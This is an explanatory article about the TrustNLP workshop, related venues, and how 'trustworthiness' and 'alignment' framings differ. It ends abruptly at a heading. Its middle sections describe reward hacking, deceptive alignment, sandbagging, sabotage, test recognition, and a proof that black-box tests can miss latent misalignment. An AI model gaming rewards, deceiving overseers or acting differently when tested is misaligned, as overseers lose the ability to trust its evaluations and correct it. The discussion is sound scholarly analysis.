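# The TrustNLP workshop, the venues around it and its influence on AI safety research

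## TrustNLP and the workshops around it

TrustNLP, the Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, is a yearly research meeting about language systems that people can rely on. Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of computer systems that handle human language, today mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. The workshop started in 2021 and meets alongside the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society. These are the society's annual meeting, also called ACL; its North American and European counterparts, NAACL and EACL; and EMNLP, which grew out of work on empirical methods.

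"Trustworthy AI" refers to a list of properties a system should have, such as fairness, privacy, robustness, truthfulness and explainability. "Alignment" refers to whether a system pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. TrustNLP takes its name from the first idea, while much of AI safety research is about the second. Because the workshop is part of mainstream NLP, it could lead language researchers into safety work. Whether it does depends partly on what kind of workshop it is and on how many related venues could do the same.

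### What an ACL workshop is

A workshop is a meeting on one subject that a small group of researchers runs alongside a larger conference, usually for a day or two and sometimes for half a day. For 2026, ACL invited proposals of at most four pages, half on the topic and half on the people involved. A committee judged them on originality, likely impact, the organisers' experience and the ethics of the plan, with the stated aim of accepting as many good proposals as possible. The organisers of an accepted workshop publicise it, review the submissions, produce the proceedings and run the event. ACL's only financial help is one free registration for an invited speaker, so the organisers have to fund everything else. Conference chairs consider the organisers' preferences but decide which conference hosts each workshop, so the host in a given year is weak evidence of the audience the organisers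 wanted.

Workshop papers are either archival or non-archival. Archival papers appear in the official proceedings, which ACL keeps in a free online library called the ACL Anthology. They count as published, so their authors cannot publish them again elsewhere. Non-archival papers get a talk or poster but stay out of the proceedings, so the proceedings don't show everything presented at a workshop. Their authors may still send them to a journal or a bigger conference, or may already have published them there.

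### Six editions of TrustNLP

In the introduction to the first proceedings, TrustNLP (2021), the founders complained that researchers in their field had begun to ask for fairness and privacy as well as accuracy, but rarely considered these demands together. Their example was a conflict between fairness and privacy. Checking that a system treats groups of users equally requires knowing which group each user belongs to, and privacy protection hides that information. The founders borrowed the Trustworthy ML Initiative's definition of trustworthy models as "explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal, and robust". Their successors used the same five adjectives in 2026.

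| Year | Host conference | Archival papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NAACL | 8 |
| 2022 | NAACL | 8 |
| 2023 | ACL | 28 |
| 2024 | NAACL | 21 |
| 2025 | NAACL | 38 |
| 2026 | ACL | 41 |

These counts, 144 papers in all, come from *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a six-year study whose authors are mostly past or present organisers. The Anthology's page *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)* lists one more paper for each year from 2021 to 2025, presumably because it counts each volume's front matter. The big jump, from 8 papers to 28, came in 2023, at the first edition after ChatGPT's release.

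The most complete submission figures are for 2025, when the organisers accepted 45 of 66 submissions, about two-thirds, according to TrustNLP's *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025). The introduction to that volume gives 37 papers in the proceedings, but its table of contents lists 38, the same number Gupta and colleagues give. By that count, seven accepted papers were not in the proceedings. The 2025 programme had three keynotes, an industry panel, a session of talks and a poster session. In 2026 the workshop ran for one morning, on 4 July, at the ACL meeting in San Diego.

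Some papers reach the workshop through larger conferences. In 2026, authors could use a fast track if their work already had reviews from ACL, EMNLP, EACL or the society's shared reviewing pool and its average score for soundness or for excitement was above 2.75. They attached the old reviews and a note on their revisions. Authors with a paper in Findings, the ACL conference's secondary publication, could present it at the workshop in non-archival form. Both routes bring in work first intended for a larger conference, so the workshop gives it an audience but is unlikely to have prompted it.

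#### Who runs it and who pays

Seven of the thirteen organisers named in TrustNLP's 2026 call for papers, on ACL's website, list an Amazon affiliation. Six of them are in a group called Nova RAI (Nova is Amazon's family of models, and RAI usually stands for responsible AI). Two more organisers work at Meta and one at Capital One. The call names three sponsors: Amazon, Meta and Capital One. In 2021, five of the seven organisers had ties to Amazon, four through Alexa AI and one as a visiting academic. Four of those founding organisers were still listed in 2026.

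The three organisers who work for sponsors other than Amazon, Ninareh Mehrabi, Anil Ramakrishna and Anoop Kumar, all listed Amazon as their employer in the 2025 proceedings. So ten of the thirteen people on the 2026 list have worked there recently. They look more like one circle of colleagues, some of whom have changed jobs, than three companies joining forces. It is less clear that the sponsorship followed them, because Capital One was already a sponsor in 2025, when Kumar's listed employer was still Amazon.

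Organisers choose the topics, speakers and reviewers, so employees of companies that build or deploy language models set the agenda. That could tilt the workshop towards problems related to products, and "industry applications" has been a topic since the first edition. But this doesn't mean that the companies decide which papers get in. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, and an employee who organises a workshop is not necessarily carrying out company policy. The money also has an innocent explanation, since ACL's rules require workshops to find their own funding. The 2026 organisers said that they would spend theirs on diversity, participation and mentoring.

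Many of these organisers work on responsible AI for a living, and their jobs would have led them to safety-related research anyway. Their involvement in it therefore cannot count as evidence that TrustNLP draws people into such work.

### The neighbours at NLP conferences

TrustNLP's 2026 call lists thirteen topics, including privacy-preserving training, data unlearning, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), culture and causal inference. That breadth is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' description of the workshop's scope as deliberately narrow and centred on generative and interactive language systems. Most of these topics have a workshop of their own. ACL's published programme for its 2026 annual meeting alone included the seventh Workshop on Privacy in NLP, the fourth on cross-cultural questions, the first on stereotypes across cultures and the sixth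 on equality, diversity and inclusion. Red-teaming and hallucination (when a model confidently invents facts) are the main TrustNLP topics without an obvious dedicated workshop on that programme.

Three older workshop series overlap most with TrustNLP. The longest-running is the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), which began in 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online. Its tenth edition was due at EMNLP on 29 October 2026, according to WOAH's *Third Call for Papers*. The organisers asked for detection methods, datasets, taxonomies and evaluation procedures for hate speech, harassment and misinformation, and for studies of how abuse spreads and of the law and ethics of moderating it. WOAH's main subject is one of TrustNLP's listed topics, "Toxic Language Detection and Mitigation". WOAH's call also covers bias in existing detectors, which falls under TrustNLP's fairness heading.

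WOAH's researchers mostly study what people post and what platforms do about it, while TrustNLP's usually study the models. WOAH also reaches further outside computing, to lawyers, psychologists and political scientists, and it accepts reports from civil-society groups with no maximum length. For the anniversary, its organisers criticised their own field for too often favouring detection over intervention and widely spoken languages over others.

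BlackboxNLP, the workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for NLP, began in 2018. It has met at EMNLP every year except 2019, when it was at ACL, according to its website. The ninth edition was scheduled for Budapest on 28 October 2026, a day before WOAH at the same conference. The workshop covers which facts researchers can read from a model's internal representations, how the model reasons, what it memorises, and whether they can steer its output. This fully covers TrustNLP's topic of explainability and interpretability and comes close to its topic of model editing, but BlackboxNLP does not list fairness, privacy or toxicity among its topics. In 2026 it added a special track for papers that try to reproduce well-known interpretability results because, the organisers said, some popular methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned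 nothing. Researchers concerned with AI safety also publish at BlackboxNLP, so it is a second candidate for the role one might assign to TrustNLP.

The Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP (GeBNLP) has run since 2019. Its sixth edition took place at ACL 2025 in Vienna, and the seventh was set for 9 November 2026 as a remote-only event at ACL's Asia-Pacific conference. *Call for Papers* (Basta, 2026) asked for ways to measure and reduce bias, work on languages other than English and on non-Western settings, and studies of how gender combines with race, disability, age or nationality. These subjects all fit TrustNLP's topics of fairness and culturally aware models. TrustNLP's 2025 proceedings contain three papers with gender in the title, and one of the eight papers at its first edition measured gender bias across languages.

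The workshops' topics overlap heavily, but none of their 36 organisers in 2026 worked on more than one of them. TrustNLP had thirteen organisers, WOAH seven, and BlackboxNLP and GeBNLP eight each. TrustNLP and GeBNLP both had organisers from Meta. TrustNLP has kept what Gupta and colleagues call a stable core, whereas WOAH advertised for new organisers on a mailing list (Calabrese, 2026, *Join Us in Organising the 11th Edition of the WOAH Workshop!*).

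The workshops have separate committees, but their communities may still overlap. Jennifer Mickel, who reviewed for TrustNLP in 2025, and Zeerak Talat, who organises WOAH, were both among the organisers of a workshop on evaluation methods at ACL 2026, held in the afternoon after TrustNLP's morning session. Stefan Arnold published in both the TrustNLP and BlackboxNLP proceedings of 2023, each time on methods that alter text to protect privacy.

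### The neighbours at machine-learning conferences

Workshops on safety and trust at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, are shorter-lived. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 was the most explicitly focused on safety, and its themes were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Robustness was also a named theme of TrustNLP.

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) resembles TrustNLP more closely. It ran at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024 and moved in October 2025 to COLM, a newer conference devoted to language models. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* covers fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety together, and its list of topics begins with security, privacy and bias. Except for the venue, it could be a TrustNLP call for papers. SoLaR's speakers have leaned further towards long-term questions. In 2025 Yulia Tsvetkov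 spoke on the safety and ethics of health agents, and David Duvenaud spoke on how institutions and states might seek power once AI has reached general human-level ability.

The word "trust" has become common in ICLR workshop titles. *Building Trust in Language Models and Applications*, in 2025, covered reliability, explanation, robustness, unlearning and fairness, nearly the same topics as TrustNLP. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, held in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026, covered images, audio and time series as well as language. Its organisers asked for work on interpretability, robustness, uncertainty, the monitoring of models in use and the safety of AI agents. They accepted 20 papers for short talks and 124 as posters, a total equal to the 144 archival papers that TrustNLP has published in six years. The comparison slightly favours ICLR, because all the workshop's papers were non-archival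 and could still be published elsewhere, but it shows how many papers a one-day workshop on trust can offer researchers who are meeting safety topics for the first time.

A workshop's title can be a poor guide to its contents. Some of the papers accepted for that day covered fairness in intensive-care data and watermarks. Others covered sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and the detection of sabotage by AI agents, which are both central subjects in alignment research.

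NeurIPS hosted two related workshops in 2025. ResponsibleFM, in Mexico City, covered the ethics and social effects of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. TrustLLM, in San Diego, covered new risks in models that reason at length, and its first invited speaker was Yoshua Bengio. The workshops NeurIPS has accepted for December 2026 include Trustworthy AI Evaluation, Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems and the third edition of Agents in the Wild, which covers safety and security. Each workshop will run in person for seven to nine hours on one day between 11 and 13 December, in Sydney, Paris or Atlanta.

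No organiser of Principled Design appears on TrustNLP's lists for 2021, 2025 or 2026. The connections are looser, as they are on the NLP side. Nanyun Peng, a keynote speaker in Rio, had served on the first TrustNLP programme committee. Canyu Chen, one of about 45 reviewers for TrustNLP in 2025, is also an organiser of ResponsibleFM, according to NeurIPS's published workshop list. Reviewing a few papers is a small commitment, so links like these show little more than acquaintance.

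### Where two papers could go

A paper on detecting toxic language is in scope for both TrustNLP and WOAH, but the two workshops had different deadlines in 2026. TrustNLP's deadline for direct submissions was 5 March, with decisions on 28 April. WOAH's was 26 June, so a group whose paper TrustNLP rejected still had about two months to revise it and submit it to WOAH.

The content should matter more. If the paper is about filtering a language model's output, it best suits TrustNLP's audience. If it is about comments on a platform, especially if moderators or the targets of abuse helped label the data, WOAH has the reviewers who can judge it. This division is only a tendency, since the 2025 TrustNLP proceedings include a paper on detecting implicit hate speech. The group could also publish the paper at TrustNLP and then present a two-page summary at WOAH, which accepts non-archival summaries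 of work published elsewhere.

A paper that probes a model for gender bias has more options. Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal representations to find out whether they encode some property, here gender. TrustNLP (March deadline), BlackboxNLP (July) and GeBNLP (September) would all have considered such a paper in 2026, and the choice among them depends on which part of the work is new.

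A group with a better probe, or with evidence that older probes give misleading results, would do best to submit to BlackboxNLP. Reviewers there care about method, and the organisers of the special track ask for controls such as random baselines. GeBNLP is a better venue for a finding about gender, though its organisers encourage authors to go beyond two genders and to discuss other demographic traits. TrustNLP suits a paper that links the internal pattern to another property, for example by showing that removing the bias makes the model less accurate or harder to explain. The founders originally intended the workshop for papers that make such links.

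Some papers would fit more than one of these workshops. At TrustNLP in 2025, Mahdi Zakizadeh and Mohammad Taher Pilehvar published a study of how pretrained models encode gender. Hao Sun and John Hewitt had earlier traced one source of gender bias in a Chinese language model to the senses it had learned for particular characters, and reduced the bias by intervening on those senses. Their paper appeared in *Proceedings of the 6th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, edited by Belinkov, Hao and colleagues (2023). Either paper would also have fit the other's workshop, or GeBNLP.

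Dual submission further blurs the boundaries between venues. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* lets authors submit an archival paper to a second venue at the same time if that venue agrees, but they must withdraw it from the other venue if BlackboxNLP accepts it. The rules for non-archival work are looser. In 2026 the gender-probing group could have presented its paper as a poster at ICLR in April, published it at TrustNLP in July and presented a two-page abstract of it at BlackboxNLP in October. A count of accepted papers would then include the work three times, while a count of proceedings papers would include it once.

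## Trustworthiness and alignment as two ways to define the problem

TrustNLP's founders defined trustworthiness with a list of adjectives, which was already the usual method in AI policy. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Each came with questions for developers to answer. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* with a different list of seven. NIST described a trustworthy system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair.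 It warned that working on these characteristics one at a time would not make a system trustworthy, because they often trade off against each other.

Two benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, scored models against lists like these. DecodingTrust (2023), by Boxin Wang and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. TrustLLM (2024), by Yue Huang, Lichao Sun and colleagues, shares its name with the NeurIPS workshop. It set out eight principles and tested more than a dozen models on six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It did not test the other two, transparency and accountability.

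Both benchmarks score a model separately on each property. The scores can show that a model is good at privacy and bad at fairness, but not whether improving its fairness would weaken its privacy. Gupta and colleagues criticized both benchmarks for this, much as the founders of TrustNLP had criticized the whole field in 2021. Gupta and colleagues also admitted that the workshop itself had produced no unifying framework in six editions.

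### Goals, oversight and deception

DecodingTrust found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard tests, but that hostile prompts misled it more easily, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. This looks odd from an alignment perspective, since following instructions is a large part of what alignment is supposed to achieve.

Alignment researchers start from the ways a system can go wrong while pursuing a goal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this concern to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that humans would lose control of a system far more intelligent than themselves. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned it into a technical agenda with five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration,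 and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision and earn full reward while the floor stays dirty. This is called reward hacking. It happens because the designers specified the wrong goal, and a more capable robot would only be better at exploiting that mistake.

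Scalable oversight began as the problem of supervising a system when people can't check all its work, as when a robot's owner can't inspect everything it does. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, considered the harder case in which the system is better at the task than the person supervising it. A reviewer who can't follow a proof or a long program may approve it because it looks right, and training on that approval rewards the system for producing work that looks right even when it is wrong.

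Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a further possibility, "deceptive alignment", in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A model might acquire a goal that its developers did not intend, and understand that they will change the goal if they discover it. The model would then have a reason to behave as they wish during training and testing and pursue its own goal later, so good test results would not be evidence that it has the goal they intended.

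### What each framing leaves out

None of the four trustworthiness lists has an entry for a wrongly specified goal. The closest is NIST's "valid and reliable", which covers whether a system meets the requirements for its intended use. If the requirement is "the robot sees no mess", the robot with disabled vision meets it.

The European guidelines do require human oversight, and NIST wants people to be able to step in or shut a system down. But both approaches depend on the overseer being able to tell good behaviour from bad, and that ability fails when the system is more capable than the overseer.

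The gap on deception is different because the possibility of deception casts doubt on all the other scores. TrustLLM's truthfulness tests cover false statements and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but they don't cover a model that answers well because it has recognised a test. Adding "not deceptive" to the list would only partly help, since a model that can recognise tests might pass that one too.

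Alignment texts have gaps as well. Amodei and colleagues mentioned privacy and fairness as related problems and left them to other researchers. This is a fairly natural result of defining alignment by what developers or users intend. A landlord, for example, might ask a model to choose the tenants least likely to pay late. If the model rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom belong to one ethnic group, and the landlord is satisfied, then it has done what its user intended but wronged applicants who never gave it an instruction. Privacy problems are often similar, since someone whose home address is in the training data may not be a user.

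A broader definition of alignment includes these people again. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, defined alignment by human intentions but also said that practitioners had no clear way to evaluate whether outputs fit "social norms, values, and regulations". These are different standards, since what the landlord intends may violate housing law. *Trustworthy LLMs* proposed treating alignment as the aim and using a list of trustworthiness properties to check for it. This is sensible for harms that tests can detect, but it does not address a model that behaves differently when tested.

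### Two TrustNLP papers

The contrast is easier to see in particular papers. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, which Stephanie Brandl, Emanuele Bugliarello and Ilias Chalkidis presented at TrustNLP in 2024, tests whether improving a language model's fairness also improves its explainability, and vice versa. The researchers trained models to classify short biographies, for which they knew each person's gender, and cases from the European Court of Human Rights, for which they had information on nationality. Human annotators had marked the passages that justified the correct answer. The researchers applied some methods meant to reduce bias and others meant to make models rely on the passages a person would choose, then measured the effect of each on both properties.

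It did not do so reliably. Some of the bias-reduction methods didn't even make the models fairer. This result is central within the trustworthiness framing because it means a developer cannot measure fairness and assume explainability will follow. The paper is also the kind the founders asked for.

An alignment researcher would probably find less of interest in this work, because these classifiers only sort texts into categories and nobody suspects them of having hidden goals. But the gap between a model's decision and the reasons people find convincing is relevant to alignment too. If a model can be unfair even when its reasons are convincing, or fair when they are not, then a convincing explanation is weak evidence that its behaviour is acceptable. This matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to supervise a capable system by reading its explanations.

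Yavuz Faruk Bakman, Duygu Nur Yaldiz and colleagues presented *Hair-Trigger Alignment* at the 2026 workshop. They proved that black-box tests, in which the tester sees a model's answers but not its internal workings, cannot guarantee that the model will stay aligned after its developers update it. In Gupta and colleagues' summary, a model can pass every safety test and then become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training step. Larger models have more capacity to hide such behaviour.

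A toy model with two internal numbers, u and v, shows how this is possible. Suppose its answers to harmless questions depend only on u, and its tendency to give harmful answers equals u × v. In model A, both numbers are 0. In model B, u is 0 and v is 1,000. Both models have a harmful tendency of 0 and answer every question identically, so nobody can distinguish them by asking questions. Suppose a developer then trains both on harmless examples, which raises u to 0.01 and leaves v unchanged. Model A's harmful tendency is still 0, but model B's is now 10. A real language model has billions of internal numbers, so two such models can differ in many more ways that don't show in their answers.

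This is close to the central concern of alignment researchers because it separates how a model behaves today from how it would behave in other circumstances. However, Model B is not plotting anything, and the proof shows only that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them.

Under the trustworthiness framing, the natural response is to add robustness to updates as another property and retest the model after each update. Retesting is good practice, but it cannot cover updates that nobody has made yet. The same problem can affect fairness as well as harmful answers. If u × v stood for the difference in how a model treats men and women, model B would pass a fairness audit before the update and fail it afterwards. Every score from DecodingTrust or TrustLLM therefore applies only to the version tested. Gupta and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the proceedings as a whole,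 arguing that evaluators should examine models' internal workings as well as their outputs.

### The wording of TrustNLP's calls

TrustNLP's *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2025) listed "LLM alignment" as a topic. The 2026 call on ACL's website doesn't, but has "Accountability, Safety, and Robustness". The earlier texts don't support the conclusion that the organisers were retreating from alignment, though these two lists alone suggest it.

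Dhamala's *CFP* (2021) announced eight topics for the first edition, and the same eight are in the proceedings, TrustNLP's *First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021). The front matter of TrustNLP's *2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022) has no introduction or topic list. According to Amazon Science's *Workshops on trustworthy NLP help build community*, the organisers at Amazon described the background to that edition as a growing interest in fairness and privacy. The evidence for the next two years is the introductions to TrustNLP's *Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023) and TrustNLP's *Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024).

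| Year | Text | Safety | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Topic list | Absent | Absent |
| 2023 | Introduction | Among three example aims, with fairness and privacy | Absent |
| 2024 | Introduction | Among four, with fairness, privacy and transparency | Absent |
| 2025 | Topic list | In one topic of eleven | In one topic of eleven |
| 2026 | Topic list | In three topics of thirteen | Absent |

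The middle rows are weaker evidence than the others because they come from introductions rather than topic lists. Even so, "safety" had appeared by 2023 and became more prominent, while "alignment" appeared once, which is too little to show a trend.

In the 2025 list of topics, alignment shared a single item with fairness, human preference elicitation (asking people which outputs they prefer) and participatory NLP, which involves the people a system affects in its design. Grouped this way, alignment is mostly about finding out what people want. The list did not include deception or the oversight of more capable systems under any name.

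The topic may have been dropped by accident during editing. The 2026 list includes accountability, ethics and causal inference, which were on the 2021 list but not the 2025 one, so the organisers may have revised an older list. They clearly had not lost interest, because Gupta and colleagues wrote that by 2025–2026 questions of trust had come to include whether researchers could "mechanistically verify alignment". The workshop accepted Bakman's paper even though no listed topic matched it.

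The word "alignment" is an unreliable marker in the proceedings. The 2023 introduction did not mention alignment, but that year Yejin Bang and colleagues published a paper on making classifiers' judgements "explicitly aligned with human values". A search for "align" would find that paper, but it would also find *FactAlign*, a 2024 paper that used the word in an older technical sense, for matching up corresponding pieces of information, to detect hallucinations.

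### Objections and replies

Most of the public argument has been between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", a division that does not exactly match the one between trustworthiness and alignment. Roytburg and Miller place fairness, accountability and transparency under ethics, and robustness and alignment under safety. TrustNLP's topics come from both, but the objections still apply to it because they are about which of those topics deserve researchers' time.

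Some engineers complain that ethics research gives advice too vague to implement, which is a much fairer criticism of broad social critique than of the topics at TrustNLP. An engineer can't work out from a call for "justice" what to change in a model's training. Differential privacy, which was on the workshop's 2021 list of topics, has an exact definition. For a chosen number ε, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Little in alignment research is as precise. Some advice from ethics researchers, such as proposals for regulation or for giving affected people a say, is meant for governments and managers rather than engineers.

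Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that "alignment" is vague too. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, they compared it to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that many groups can rally behind because it has no fixed meaning. They asked researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour they care about, how they define them, and who decides. Researchers can take this care without dropping the word. Bakman and colleagues, for example, had to define alignment exactly in order to prove anything about it. The meaning of "trustworthy" is hardly more stable, since the lists above differ in both the number of properties and their names, but a list at least commits its author to something that others can check.

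The most heated objection is that work on extreme risks draws money, talent and attention away from harms that AI is already causing, often to marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, which gives some reason to doubt that this has happened in published research. But nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the work on extreme risks, and the objection is also about funding and political attention, which paper counts do not measure.

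Roytburg and Miller call the two programmes complementary rather than settling the dispute, arguing that a safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable. The first claim is harder to accept than the second, because a system that perfectly obeys an unjust owner is under control, and calling it unsafe for that reason builds justice into the definition of safety.

Another reply is that safety has always covered more than extreme risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety research and found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, including robustness to attack and interpretability. They argued that equating safety with threats to human survival puts off researchers who doubt those threats. Their result depends partly on how they defined safety, because a review that counts robustness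 as safety will find plenty of present-day work. Focusing on peer-reviewed research also misses much of the writing on extreme risk, which often appears on blogs and in company reports.

TrustNLP's potential to draw researchers into AI safety depends on how safety research is defined. If it includes robustness and interpretability, the workshop's call for papers already covered safety in 2021, and researchers who submitted such work were already in the field. Under a definition limited to wrongly specified goals, oversight and deception, the workshop could have drawn those researchers in, but far fewer of its papers would count as evidence that it did.

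## What the papers are about at TrustNLP and at the larger conferences

Gupta and colleagues counted nine papers mainly about machine ethics and safety among the 41 at TrustNLP in 2026, and none in 2021. This suggests that the workshop is moving towards AI safety, although the workshop also grew fivefold over the same period, safety papers multiplied at the larger conferences too, and a few of the nine are not what most people would call safety research.

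### Six years of topics

One of the study's authors read the titles and abstracts of all 144 archival papers and marked which of six "trust dimensions" each paper was mainly about. A paper could have several labels or none. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, labelled the papers separately from the same instructions. The three sets of labels matched exactly for 87 papers. The author then reviewed the other 57 and chose their final labels, and could see the models' labels while doing so.

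Gupta and colleagues adapted the dimensions from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. They merged safety with machine ethics, moved toxicity under fairness, and added explainability because it dominated the early editions. Their safety label covers alignment with human values, guardrails, harmful output and moral reasoning. They put red-teaming and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) under robustness, and hallucination under truthfulness.

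| Trust dimension | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and Bias | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 6 (15%) |
| Robustness and Adversarial | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 8 (21%) | 8 (20%) |
| Privacy | 1 (13%) | 0 | 6 (21%) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Machine Ethics and Safety | 0 | 2 (25%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) | 9 (22%) |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 14 (37%) | 13 (32%) |
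| Explainability | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (7%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (32%) |

The percentages are shares of each year's papers. Safety's share fell from 25% in 2022 to 8% in 2025, then rose to 22% in 2026, so the growth that Gupta and colleagues describe as steady came from a single year. The 2022 figure is based on two papers, one about the moral judgements of a model called Delphi and one about responsibility in outsourced AI. Fairness is the most consistent theme by number of papers, but its share was lowest in 2026.

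Truthfulness has grown as a topic on either measure. The study's abstract gives the share as 37% of papers "by 2025-2026", but that is the share for 2025 alone. For the two years together, it is 34% (27 of 79 papers).

Explainability came back in a different form. In 2021 and 2022 researchers mostly tried to identify which parts of a text had led a classifier to its decision. Many of the 2026 papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding and altering the internal components that cause it. Zacharie Bugaud found that changing a model's activity in a single layer could easily destroy its recall of a fact but rarely repaired it. Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues found that probes that seemed to detect different kinds of reasoning were detecting the format of the task. Such errors matter to anyone who hopes to catch a deceptive model by reading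 its internal state. The 13 papers also include one that looks for words that predict fake reviews and another that compares models' explanations of their own answers with the reasons people gave.

### How reliable the labels are

The annotators agreed least about safety. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

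A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each label 14% of papers as safety papers, the same share as in the final labels. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 76% of the papers (0.14² + 0.86²), mostly because both left the label off. If they actually agreed on 88%, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.5.

Kappa between the human's first labels and the models' was 0.53 with Claude and 0.51 with Nova for safety, and 0.88 with both for privacy. Gupta and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 92.2% for Claude and 90.5% for Nova, but an annotator who never assigned any label would be right about 82% of the time, because the final labels fill only 153 of 864 possible places (144 papers times six dimensions).

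Some individual labels are hard to defend. Bakman and colleagues' proof that black-box tests cannot guarantee alignment after an update has only a robustness label, although Gupta and colleagues discuss it as safety work. Claude gave it no label. A paper on why safety-trained models refuse harmless requests also has only a robustness label, though both language models added a safety label. A dataset of Korean legal questions and a simulation of monetary policy have safety labels that neither model gave them. Correcting these four would leave the 2026 safety total at nine, but two of the nine papers would be different.

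Gupta and colleagues also make smaller slips, such as mentioning 8 safety papers and 11 on explainability in their discussion of 2026 when their table has 9 and 13. The bigger concern is that the authors, most of whom organise the workshop, chose it as a "representative case study" of the field. They did publish the labels for each paper, so readers can recount them under another definition.

### Do the topics follow new models?

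Gupta and colleagues argue that the workshop's topics follow events in AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and in 2023 there were six papers each on robustness, truthfulness and privacy, which had been rare or absent before. The 2024 papers on trade-offs, such as the one between fairness and explainability, came after the release of stronger models and freely downloadable ones. The workshop turned to safety and mechanistic interpretability in 2025 and 2026, after the arrival of agents and systems that handle images or sound.

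The change in 2023 is the best supported. The title of one paper that year, "Can We Trust the Evaluation on ChatGPT?", leaves little doubt that ChatGPT prompted the change. The small size of the early editions probably doesn't explain it. If a fifth of the papers had always been about robustness, the chance of finding none among the 16 papers of 2021 and 2022 would have been about 3%.

Still, several of the new papers had little to do with chatbots. One defended BERT, a model from 2018, and another tested language models for Tibetan script. The number of privacy papers fell back to zero in 2024, even though far more people were typing personal information into chatbots than in 2022.

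The later steps are weaker. Companies release important models every year, so some release comes before every edition, and the study matched releases to topics in hindsight, as it acknowledges. Trade-offs were also the founders' subject in 2021, well before the releases that supposedly led to the topic. The study concludes that the lag is a stable several months, but no one can measure a lag in months from a workshop that meets once a year.

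If the claim is even roughly right, researchers who published at TrustNLP were reacting to the same products as everyone else, which is evidence against the idea that the workshop led NLP researchers towards safety.

### The comparison with four NLP conferences

To find out whether the workshop was typical, Gupta and colleagues collected main-track papers from ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP between 2021 and 2026 whose titles contained at least one of 30 terms, including "bias", "privacy", "alignment" and "hallucination". Claude sorted the resulting 2,169 papers into the six dimensions. For consistency, they also used Claude's labels for the TrustNLP papers instead of the human's final labels. The workshop's mix of topics was close to the conferences' average.

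The title filter weakens the comparison because it applied only to the conferences. All of TrustNLP's papers counted, including "Ghost Context" and "What Are They Thinking?", whose titles contain none of the terms named in the study. Many of those terms also resemble the names of the dimensions, so adding a few more privacy terms, for example, would probably have raised privacy's share at the conferences.

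A bigger problem here is that the reported comparison pools all the years, so it can't show whether the workshop leads or follows the conferences. TrustNLP could have taken up hallucination two years before the conferences or two years after them, and the pooled shares might look the same. The comparison does suggest that TrustNLP isn't unusually focused on safety, since its share of safety papers is about the same as the share among trust-related papers at the main conferences.

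### Safety at the main NLP conferences

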